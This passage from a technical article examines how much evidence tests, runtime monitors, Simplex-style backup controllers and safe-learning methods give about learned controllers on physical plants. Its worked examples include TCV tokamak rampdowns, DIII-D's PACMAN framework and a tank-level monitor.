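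Lockheed Martin also tested an agent for evading missiles, first in simulation and then at more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Army Recognition, a trade publication, says the behaviour transferred consistently. But a test point is one planned manoeuvre, and a single flight can include many, so 100 test points provide much less evidence than 100 flights.

### Nine rampdowns on TCV

Wang and colleagues published much more detail about their failures. They studied the rampdown, the end of a tokamak discharge, when operators reduce the plasma's current and heating. A plasma can hold only so much density for its current, and operators track this with the Greenwald fraction:

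f = π·a²·n/I

Here n is the density in units of 10²⁰ electrons per cubic metre, a is half the plasma's width in metres, and I is the current in megaamperes. Disruption becomes likely as f approaches 1. Halving the current at the same density and width doubles f, so a rampdown meant to prevent a disruption can cause one if it is too fast.

The team built a simulator from simple equations for the plasma's energy and density, with neural networks for the parts that physicists model poorly. They trained it on 311 past discharges and checked it on another 131. Only five past discharges came near the high pressure and density they wanted to study, and all five had incomplete rampdowns.

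They then used reinforcement learning to decide how the current, heating, height and width should change over time. The policy's only input was time, so it produced a fixed plan, which TCV's conventional controllers carried out. The experiment therefore tests a learned simulator and the plans made with it, but provides little evidence about a network that reacts to the plasma in real time. Engineers can inspect a fixed plan completely before running it. Wang and colleagues consider this use of reinforcement learning easier to apply to future safety-critical tokamaks than real-time control.

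The goal was to bring the plasma down to 40 kA of current and 0.5 kilojoules (kJ) of stored energy. Before the experiment's nine shots, the existing plan had failed twice, with disruptions at about 80 kA and 4 kJ.

| Shot | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81635 | First learned plan | Reached the goal, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Tests to find a software fault | Fault not yet fixed |
| 81751 | Software fault fixed | Disrupted after a vertical drift |
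| 81830 | Retrained with errors in the plasma's position | Ended safely |
| 82875, 82876 | Retrained again | Ended safely |
| 82877, 82878 | Starting current raised from 140 to 170 kA | Ended safely |

The software fault that made the plasma follow its planned shape poorly in shot 81635 was in older code in TCV's control system. Better plasma physics in the simulator would not have revealed the fault, and a hardware-in-the-loop test would have revealed it only if the test had included the same code.

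The disruption in shot 81751 had a different cause. The plasma sat slightly further from the inner wall than planned, and this small error made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Without it, the plan would have been acceptable.

The team then retrained with random gap errors. Shot 82875 had similar errors, but its instability hardly changed, probably because the new plan kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, whose metal resists vertical movement. With almost no gap error, the old plan was more stable than the new one, so a comparison without errors would have favoured the old plan, even though the plasma had disrupted under it.

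One pair of shots could differ for many reasons, so the team also ran both plans through a physics model with 1.5 cm errors in the plasma's half-width. The instability grew more slowly under the new plan almost throughout, which supports the team's explanation. But the team learned from a disruption which error to include, and engineers on a power plant would have had to think of it beforehand.

Wang and colleagues compared the final current and stored energy in their shots with those in past high-performance shots. The reduction in stored energy was statistically significant (p < 0.05) whether or not they counted the two debugging shots, but the reduction in current was significant only without them. Excluding the two shots is reasonable when judging the plans, but an operator who wants to know how often a new system will fail should count software faults too. Wang and colleagues advise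 caution because the samples are small and a tokamak changes from day to day, partly with the condition of its walls.

### Predicting the result first

TCV had no rampdown data for a high-performance plasma at 170 kA. Before the last two shots, the team used the simulator to choose a plan and predict a range of outcomes.

Shot 82878 stayed largely within that range, and the predictions of stored energy and density were accurate. The largest errors probably came from poor control of the plasma's shape, and the plasma left its high-confinement state earlier than expected. Shot 82877 strayed further from the predictions. It lost a heating beam and began with a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the plasma's magnetic surfaces. The simulator included neither fault. Both shots ended safely. The safe ending of shot 82877 shows that the plan had enough margin for those faults on that occasion,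 but it is not evidence that the simulator was accurate.

A prediction made before a test is stronger evidence than a fit made afterward because nobody can adjust it to match the result. Suppose a good simulator's predicted range contains the result nine times in ten and a poor simulator's does so three times in ten. A successful prediction then triples the odds that the simulator is good, and a miss divides them by seven. If the engineers can adjust the simulator after seeing the result, good and poor simulators will both match it nearly every time, so a match barely changes the odds.

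A successful test is also weaker evidence when the predicted range is wide. If the range is so wide that a poor simulator's would contain the result eight times in ten, success raises the odds that the simulator is good by only an eighth. Correctly predicting that the plasma will end safely is likewise weaker evidence than correctly predicting a curve of stored energy over time, because many wrong simulators would also predict a safe ending.

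Several successful predictions may also provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. The TCV simulator calculates the Greenwald fraction from the density, current and width, and one version of beta from the stored energy and current. The plan fixes the current and width in advance, so if the simulator predicts the density and stored energy correctly, it will almost certainly get the Greenwald fraction and that version of beta right too. Wang and colleagues say they calculated the temperature and density profiles, which describe how these quantities vary from the plasma's centre to its edge, only after the shots.

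They also caution that the simulator can make large errors in the worst 5% of rampdowns. They chose some of the uncertainty ranges for training ad hoc, after spotting problems during the experiment, and the beam loss shows that the ranges did not cover every uncertainty. They suggest that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar plans, because the learned ones were fairly simple.

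### What a run without failures proves

The last five TCV shots all ended safely. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller passes all five of its trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45%. A controller that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five about one time in 20, and one that fails 10% of the time would do so 59% of the time.

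| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. The same rule applies to continuous operation, so showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. That is about 340 years on one plant, or a little over three years on 100 identical plants. If one failure occurs during the test, it takes about 4.7 million hours.

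Some targets are far stricter, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a single copy of a system with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

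The bound ignores anything engineers knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take a Bayesian approach, which combines prior beliefs with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen T hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is

T/(T+t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a run of n successful trials, the corresponding formula gives an expected success rate of (n+1)/(n+2). After five safe rampdowns, that rate is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the next one fails. This figure is an average, so it is lower than the 45% upper bound.

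Engineers do not start from ignorance, and could argue that physics and simulation justify a more favourable prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a modest test adds little to such a belief. An engineer who claims, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have practically believed this before the test. For a learned controller, much of that prior belief comes from the simulator, whose accuracy is in doubt. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) addresses the choice of prior by calculating the least favourable prediction across a collection of priors. This protects against an optimistic choice, provided the collection is wide enough.

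Combining several controllers does not avoid the need for an impractically long test, because it would take one to establish that the controllers fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently, but could fail as often as about once in 100 hours if they fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which shared failures were much more common than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Shared failures would probably be even more common among three policies trained in the same simulator, because none would have experienced the effects that the simulator omits.

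A separate protection system can relax the controller's failure-rate target. If it stops 99 out of 100 dangerous failures, the controller may fail 100 times as often, and would need 30,000 hours of testing instead of three million. But engineers would then need evidence for the 99%. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also starts from the problem that testing before use cannot establish the failure rates that avionics require.

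### From passed tests to a safe controller

The statistical bound supports a safety claim only if the test conditions resembled those in service, the trials were independent, the plant and policy stayed the same, and the testers would have noticed a failure.

Tests often differ from service because operators avoid dangerous conditions during testing. Suppose 300 successful runs cover the conditions found in 99% of service. The failure probability in those conditions is at most about 1%, but the policy could fail every time in the remaining 1% of service, so the overall bound is about 2%. Further tests in the same conditions cannot bring the overall bound below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no accepted way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

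Engineers can make tests more demanding than normal use, as they do when they overload a bridge. Littlewood and Strigini object that software usually lacks an identifiable stress that brings it gradually closer to failure. A control loop does have some such stresses, including delay. With the omitted lags and a gain of 20, the loop can tolerate about 0.05 seconds of extra delay. An engineer could add 0.03 seconds in the control computer and check that the swings still die out. This would test the margin for unknown lags without the engineer having to identify them. But a neural network can behave differently in another part of its operating range, so the engineer would have to repeat the test there.

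Trials on the same day share their weather, wear and calibration. Suppose a policy fails on every hot day and one day in ten is hot. Fifty runs on a single day have a 90% chance of showing no failure, and the formula would then give a bound of 6%, below the true failure rate of 10%. Spreading the runs over many days helps, and a cautious analyst would count days instead of runs. The X-62A intercepts have the same problem. If none of the 27 failed, the bound would be 10.5% if each intercept counted as an independent trial, but 31% if each of the eight flights did.

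The requirement that the policy stay unchanged is hard to meet during development. The TCV team retrained after four of the nine shots, so the five safe rampdowns did not all test the same plan. Only two tested a plan for 170 kA, and two successes give a bound of 78%. Discarding all earlier results seems too harsh, since each change was meant to correct a known problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that carry evidence from an old version to a new one, on the assumption that the change was an improvement.

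That assumption is risky for a neural network, because retraining to fix one response can alter many others. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much unreliability a bad fix can add. Engineers could compare the old and new networks' commands across all recorded states and retest wherever they differ, but this would miss differences in unrecorded states.

Repeated fixes bring diminishing returns even when they work, because the common faults appear early, leaving the rare ones. In a test of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time to failure rose about 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total test time rose almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

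The plant can also change after testing. Wear can lengthen the lags that the simulation left out, making a policy unstable even though it passed its tests. Test results from a new plant therefore need either an expiry date or ongoing measurements that would reveal the wear.

Whether a test counts as a failure can depend on how failure is defined. TCV shot 81635 reached its targets for current and energy and then disrupted, so it met its stated goal but counts as a failure if judged on avoiding disruptions. Defining failure before the test prevents testers from choosing a favourable definition afterwards.

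When a safety pilot or automatic monitor intervenes in a test, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts can replay the event in simulation without the intervention, but the answer depends on the simulator. Counting every intervention as a failure is more cautious.

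Poor records can also mislead analysts. A car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and a log may record only that it failed, without the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that an analyst using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

If each of the four conditions independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 81%, so doubt about the conditions can outweigh the statistical uncertainty. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates often prove wrong, and does not attribute this to dishonesty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their 1993 paper and say they would now emphasize such doubts more and express them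 as probabilities. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford.

### Faster tests and rarer events

Accelerated testing runs trials faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate how much this could help if each test input takes a tenth of a second and the system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions.

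| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |

The table describes tests of software alone, where the computer can supply the next input immediately. Tests on a real chemical plant whose controller acts once an hour can't run that fast, because a vessel that takes an hour to heat still takes an hour in a test. To go faster, engineers must simulate the vessel, and the test then misses whatever the simulator omits. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

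Rare-event testing saves time by concentrating on the cases most likely to cause failure. In importance sampling, the computer makes severe disturbances more common than in reality, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a plant fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 2.9 times in ten million. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes about 350 million ordinary simulations. If the computer instead draws disturbances centred on five standard deviations, about half of them cause failure, and roughly 570 simulations are enough.

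The method removes sampling error but not model error. If the simulator omits a lag and the real plant fails at four standard deviations, the plant's failure probability is about 110 times the estimate, and running more simulations will not correct it. The estimate also depends on knowing how often severe disturbances occur, and the frequency of the most severe ones is usually the hardest to measure. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need a validated simulator or detailed failure data.

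Engineers can apply the same idea to the plant itself by causing a rare fault deliberately, at low energy if possible. Suppose operators switch off a heating beam during ten TCV rampdowns and all ten end safely. The probability of a disruption after a beam loss is then at most 26%, with 95% confidence. If one rampdown in 100 loses a beam in normal operation, this fault causes a disruption in at most 0.26% of rampdowns. If engineers waited for the fault to occur instead, they would need more than 1,100 rampdowns without a disruption to reach the same bound. The ten tests apply only to beam losses under similar conditions, and they provide no evidence about faults that engineers did not think to test.

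## Limits and backup controllers that act when the learned controller errs

Tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to provoke, so engineers also add devices that limit the harm when a policy gives a bad command. Some of these devices belong to the protection system, which is separate from the controller. Others sit between the policy and the actuators and correct the policy's commands while the plant runs, which engineers call runtime assurance.

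The simplest device is a fixed limit on each command. If a policy commands 12 megawatts of heating and the limit is 10, the plant receives 10. The limit applies whatever went wrong inside the policy, but it does not depend on the plant's state, and 10 megawatts may be harmless for a second but ruinous if sustained for a minute. An upper limit also cannot prevent a failure that happens at low values. In shot 201382 on DIII-D, the plasma's boundary moved towards the wall while the total coil currents were unusually low, so a cap on those currents would not have stopped it.

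An interlock blocks or stops an action when a measurement crosses a limit. In a hard-wired interlock, the sensor's signal runs through relays or simple electronics straight to the valve or power supply, so the interlock still works if the control computer has crashed. The usual drawback is that an interlock ends the run, and a policy trained in simulation can trip one while doing roughly what its designers wanted. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot for lifting people whose hardware stops it when torques or joint errors exceed rated limits. The real motor control differed from the simulated version, especially at higher joint speeds. Replaying the learned movements at a third of the training frequency reduced the mismatch.

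A command filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible and leaves safe ones alone. The Simplex design instead keeps two complete controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that switches the plant from the main controller, which may not be fully verified, to a backup whose response is safe when the plant is about to violate a safety limit. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting control systems from malware, describes the principle behind Simplex as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions earlier uses in pacemakers and avionics.

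### Computing the point at which to switch

A Simplex monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the plant safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the safe states from which the backup will always keep the plant within that set. A state can satisfy every safety limit and still lie outside this set. A car heading for a wall, for example, may not have hit it yet but be too close to stop.

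Take a tank whose level must not exceed 200 cm. With the inlet valve fully open, the level rises by 2 cm per second. The valve can change that rate by at most 0.2 cm per second in each second, so closing it fully takes ten seconds. The backup simply closes it. If the level is h and it is rising at a rate q, the rate falls steadily to zero over q/0.2 seconds, and the level rises in that time by

q²/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5q²

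This is the formula for a car's braking distance, with the closing valve in place of the brakes. The state is recoverable if

h + 2.5q² ≤ 200

At full inflow the highest recoverable level is therefore 190 cm, and at half inflow it is 197.5 cm.

The monitor has to switch earlier than this because it checks the tank only once a second, and the policy may raise the level as fast as the valve allows between checks. At full inflow the level can rise another 2 cm before the next check, so the monitor switches at 188 cm. At half inflow the policy could open the valve further during that second. The level would then rise by 1.1 cm and be rising at 1.2 cm per second by the next check. Closing the valve at that point would add another 3.6 cm, so the monitor switches at 195.3 cm.

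A filter uses the same calculation but intervenes more gently. Suppose the level is 189.5 cm and rising at 1.8 cm per second, and the policy commands 2.0. Following that command would put the tank outside the recoverable set a second later. The largest rate that keeps it inside is about 1.86, so the filter sends that. But the tank would then be on the boundary, where the only safe command is to close the valve at full speed. Designers usually avoid this by also limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. If the margin must keep at least 80% of its size from one check to the next, the filter sends 1.66 and starts closing the valve early.

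For most plants, the recoverable set cannot be written as a simple formula. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the computer predicts what would happen if it accepted the policy's next command and then handed over to the backup. If that path is safe, it accepts the command and stores the backup's plan. If the check fails or takes too long, the plant follows the last stored plan. The backup can therefore be a neural network. In one case study, a design with neural network backups provably prevented collisions between modelled F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

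### The argument for running a less-proven controller

The plant stays in the recoverable set whatever the policy commands, provided that the monitor detects danger in time and does not fail in the same situations as the policy, the backup always recovers the plant from that point, and switching creates no new hazard. Under these conditions, engineers need strong evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can be far simpler than a neural network. The policy only has to be good enough that the backup seldom takes over.

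Timely detection depends on how fast the plant moves and how long the check takes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares methods of checking. Predicting all the states that a plant could reach is thorough but slow. Checking one control period ahead against a condition worked out beforehand takes very little computation, but the result is only as reliable as that condition. Either method would work for the tank, but a monitor for the tallest TCV plasma would have about a tenth of a millisecond for each check.

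An omitted variable does the most direct damage to the backup's ability to recover. The calculation for the tank assumed that the valve starts closing at once and at its rated speed. If the real valve sticks for three seconds first, or has become half as fast, a monitor that still switches at 188 cm may act too late for the backup to recover.

| Real valve | Highest recoverable level at full inflow | Peak level after a late switch |
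|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 190 cm | 200 cm |
| Sticks for 3 s | 184 cm | 206 cm |
| Closes at half speed | 180 cm | 210 cm |
| Both faults | 174 cm | 216 cm |

(The level passes a check at 188 cm and reaches 190 cm before the backup takes over.)

The real recoverable set is smaller than the computed one in every row but the first, so the monitor switches too late and the tank overflows. Engineers can correct this by adding a margin. If the margin allows for a valve with both faults, the monitor switches at 172 cm, and the policy cannot use the top 28 cm of the tank whenever the inflow is at its maximum.

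The engineers still have to guess how bad the valve might be, but they can check the guess with a simple test. They can run the tank at full inflow to 100 cm, trigger the backup and measure how much further the level rises. A rise of 16 cm instead of 10 would expose the sticking valve even if no one had thought of that fault, and repeating the test every month would catch wear. A learned policy is harder to check because its behaviour at one level may reveal little about its behaviour at another.

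Unstable plants need larger margins. The plant from earlier sections multiplies a deviation by 1.05 at each step. If its commands are limited to between −1 and 1, the backup can recover only from deviations below 20, because at 20 the plant adds 1 per step and the strongest possible correction removes 1. If the actuator has 40% of its modelled strength, this threshold drops to 8. With a full-strength actuator, a delay of ten steps lets the deviation grow by 63% before the backup has any effect, which lowers the threshold from 20 to about 12. In the tallest TCV plasma, a delay of ten control steps, or one millisecond, would cut the recoverable drift to about a quarter. Tightening the command limit also reduces the deviations from which the backup can recover, if both controllers share that limit.

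### Shared blind spots

A monitor built from the same plant model as the policy can miss errors that the model causes, but designers often have only one good model. In the small control system whose simulator omits two lags, a policy with a gain of 100 makes the real plant oscillate. A monitor using that simulator would predict from any state that the error was about to shrink, so it would never switch to the backup. The monitor can instead respond to the measured size of the swings, which requires no model of the lags. The old controller, which has a gain of 20, is a suitable backup because it has already run on the real plant.

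Researchers have trained some recent filters entirely inside a learned model of the plant, which can lead to unsafe behaviour when the model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the filter according to the model's observed prediction errors. The method was tested on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm, and it can respond only to errors that already appear in the measurements.

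Adding copies of the same component does not protect against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures. In the tank, a stuck float gauge would give both the policy and the monitor a wrong reading. A separate probe at 195 cm, wired directly to a fast shut-off valve, would not depend on the gauge.

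Suppose a policy drives its plant towards danger in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses the danger in one of every 100 such runs. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 100,000 runs. If half of the policy's errors come from an omission that also makes the monitor miss the danger, an accident happens about once in 2,000 runs. Making the monitor better at catching the other half would barely change that figure.

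The monitor and backup can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee requires the monitor and backup to run correctly. If all three run on the same computer, a crash may stop them all. The design in *S3A* puts the monitor and backup on a separate chip.

### When switching itself causes trouble

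If a backup returns control when the plant is just inside the boundary, the policy can push it straight out again. Rapid switching between the two controllers, called chattering, wears out valves and can excite oscillations. It can also occur with filters. The usual fix is to return control only once the plant is well inside the boundary. For the tank, the monitor might switch to the backup at 188 cm but return control only below 170 cm. The plant may then be in a state that was absent from the policy's training, so the return of control also needs testing.

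The backup's action can also create a hazard elsewhere. Closing the tank's inlet protects the tank but may cause a pressure surge in the pipe that feeds it. Similarly, the protection systems on the inverters near Odessa protected the inverters but harmed the grid. A recoverable set that covers only one vessel or one inverter omits such effects, so engineers have to include in the model whatever the backup disturbs.

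### PACMAN on DIII-D

The control system of the DIII-D tokamak is a large example of fixed limits and error checks around learned components. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025; journal version in *Nuclear Fusion*, 2026) describes PACMAN, a common framework for running machine-learning models in that system.

PACMAN processes data in four stages. The input stage gathers measurements and checks them for problems such as a temperature below zero, a reading that is too old or a reconstruction of the plasma's shape that failed to converge. The model stage runs the neural networks. The controller stage turns their outputs into requests for heating, gas or coil current. The output stage applies minimum and maximum values to beam and microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and the currents in some of the coils. Lower-level software has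 many of the same limits, but PACMAN repeats them to stop bad requests before they reach that software.

If an essential input has an error, the controller that needs it issues no command. If two controllers request conflicting settings for the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues chose these rules for caution but acknowledge that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". They suggest that a future version could respond with a planned rampdown, though the rampdowns on TCV showed that shutting a plasma down safely is itself a control problem. PACMAN thus has limits and checks but not yet the verified backup that a Simplex design requires.

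The preprint describes five experiments.

| Task | What it adjusts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms |
| Control density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

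Only the pressure controller is a reinforcement learning policy. Researchers trained it on a plasma simulator called RAPTOR, and its outputs fully determine the heating within the fixed limits. The controller for fast-particle waves multiplies a network's estimate by an ordinary proportional gain, and it limits both the beam power and how quickly that power can change. The burst predictor passes its warnings to an existing controller.

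The tearing-mode controller includes a monitor that can act before the danger starts. A network estimates the probability that a tearing mode will form within a chosen time. Above 10%, one microwave source switches from its normal task to stabilising the place where the mode would form, and above 20% a second source joins it. The thresholds can be low because a false alarm only redirects the microwaves temporarily. They would need to be much higher if the monitor could only respond by ending the discharge.

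In Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), one team member says the network predicts the mode about 200 milliseconds ahead, and another says PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. About ten cycles fit in that time, but there isn't time for ten corrections, because a change of mirror angle takes 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, according to the preprint. After one cycle and one mirror movement, only about 80 milliseconds remain, and smoothing the probability to ignore single bad readings uses some of that.

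Vertical instabilities allow no such warning time. In the tallest TCV plasma, an uncorrected drift of one millimetre would grow to ten centimetres in about 3 milliseconds, well within a single 20-millisecond cycle. Rothstein and colleagues say PACMAN would be inappropriate for such events. The TCV policies controlled the vertical position themselves, so a backup would have to run beside them at the same 10,000 steps per second and take over within a few steps.

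The experiments are good evidence that learned models can run reliably inside a tokamak's control system. However, the preprint does not report how often the limits changed a command or what would have happened without them, so the experiments do not show how well the protective layer works.

### A backup that updates its own model

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) addresses the case in which the backup's model is wrong. The system has a "student", a policy that keeps learning on the real machine, and a "teacher", a backup controller based on physics. A trigger hands control to the teacher when the machine leaves a region set inside the true safety limits. The margin between this region and the limits allows for delays in computing, communication and the actuators.

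When it takes over, the teacher uses the latest sensor readings to update a simple linear model of the machine. It then solves a set of matrix inequalities to find feedback gains that will return the machine to the inner region without crossing a safety limit or exceeding what the actuators can deliver. The student also learns from these interventions, which supply a larger share of its training examples the closer the machine is to its limits. This makes up for how rarely such states occur.

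The proof that the teacher is safe assumes a known bound on the difference between its model and the real machine. That assumption can fail on unexpected ice. Mao and colleagues therefore add a mechanism that estimates the mismatch from live measurements and computes a compensating action. This should help when the effect of an omitted variable builds up gradually, but it is less convincing when the effect is sudden, because the mismatch has to affect the machine before the mechanism can estimate it.

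In the hardware test, a four-legged robot with a student trained in simulation walked in 15-second episodes. Its target speed was 0.35 metres per second, although the student had trained at 0.6. Real-DRL stayed within the safety limits, but a rival policy that had trained with random delays and friction did not, even when it continued to learn on the robot. By the 20th episode, after 300 seconds of walking, the student stayed safe with the teacher switched off. The complete system also coped with three combinations of kicks, sideways pushes, dropped loads of about 4 pounds and a computing fault.

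These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rate for the robot. The change of speed was also chosen to show the system's strengths. Still, the comparison suggests that randomised training and continued learning alone were not enough on this robot, and that a backup with a current model accounted for the difference.

On a simulated course with rough ground, obstacles and ice, a robot with conventional runtime assurance fell, and one with a related design called neural Simplex hit an obstacle. The teacher, which serves as the backup, finished alone in 55.5 seconds. The complete system finished in 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. The teacher's success on its own implies that safety came mainly from the backup, and that learning added speed and efficiency. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method has only one reported outcome.

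### Adapting a policy on the real plant

A policy that keeps learning on the plant could correct errors inherited from the simulator, but learning involves trying new commands. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious simulator-trained policy as the backup. Their method, SOOPER, keeps an account of "cost", a number that the designer assigns to unsafe behaviour. It allows the new policy's next command only if

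cost so far + predicted future cost under the backup < budget

Suppose a run has a budget of 10 and has used 6. If the run is predicted to use 3 more after the new command, SOOPER allows the command. If it is predicted to use 5 more, the cautious policy acts instead. SOOPER makes this prediction deliberately pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the learned model of the plant is uncertain. As data accumulates, the uncertainty falls and the cautious policy intervenes less often.

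Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within its budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes that the real plant is within the range of models considered plausible, that the cautious policy is safe for every model in that range, and that the designer knows limits on how abruptly the plant responds. In practice, they estimate uncertainty from disagreement between several neural networks. If all the networks lack the same input, their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

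A cautious policy trained in a simulator can have the same weakness. *SPiDR* (2025) trains one by randomising the simulator and penalising the policy for entering states where the simulated plants behave differently from one another. If all the simulated plants omit a lag that the real plant has, the lag causes no difference between them, so the penalty does not account for it.

On hardware, SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with commands sent 60 times a second and unmodelled delays in both the motors and the position measurements. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward, and the measured average cost stayed within the budget throughout. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a small car that does little damage when it hits a tyre. The guarantee also concerns expected cost. Like the averages in domain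 randomisation, expected cost can mask a rare disaster unless the designer sets the cost of a serious accident very high.

Other bounds show how safety depends on the amount of real data. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) summarises the plant in a short list of numbers, estimates them from N real measurements and proves that

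real cost ≤ d + L·ε(N)

Here d is the cost limit used in training, ε is the expected error in the estimated numbers, and L is how steeply the cost can change with them. If d is 10, L is 50 and ε is 0.1, the real cost could reach 15. The extra term, Lε, shrinks as the estimate improves, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy first runs on the plant.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids that first risky run by testing each new controller on data from the old one. A proven controller runs the plant while a candidate trains in the simulator. The computer applies the reweighting method described earlier to the proven controller's records and calculates an upper bound on the candidate's average cost. The candidate takes over only if this bound is below the safety limit.

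The bound comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some value m. After each run with weighted cost Y, the computer updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(m − Y))

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When it does reach 20, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the average is below m. The word "ever" matters, because it lets the engineer check after each new batch of data and stop as soon as the evidence suffices.

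A 5% risk at each update would add up, so Tangri and Calliess divide one lifetime risk allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never total more than 1 however many tests follow. Their full method, Dejavu, passes unused allowance on to later tests and reuses old data after it rejects a candidate.

The guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, which is much better than having them fail on the plant. But reweighting still requires an old controller that varies its commands. The guarantee also requires that the plant not drift between the records and the handover, and that the weights stay below a known ceiling, which is hard to ensure in long runs.

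The method can require a lot of data even when everything goes well. Suppose weighting can raise the recorded cost of a run to as much as 10, the safety limit is an average of 0.01, and the first test may use half of a 5% error allowance. Even if no run records any cost, passing the test takes about 3,700 runs. A process that repeats every few minutes would provide these in weeks, without extra risk because the old controller is running anyway, but a tokamak would take years. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated benchmarks with deliberately wrong simulators, so its conditions have not yet been tested on real hardware.

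*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports on a full-size race car whose controller started from simulated data and improved as the car drove on a single track. Some early runs failed when the researchers had collected too little real data, and the paper warns that the car can still leave its safety envelope while it adapts.

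## Safety cases, standards and the decision to put a controller into service

An operator who has test results, a monitor and a backup controller still has to decide whether they justify running the policy on the plant. On a hazardous plant, safety assessors and often a regulator will check that decision and the reasoning behind it. In many industries, a standard sets out what the reasoning must cover.

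### Verification, validation and credibility

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it is good enough for its purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), developed partly in response to the investigation of the *Columbia* shuttle accident, applies both ideas to simulators. For a simulator, validation measures how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

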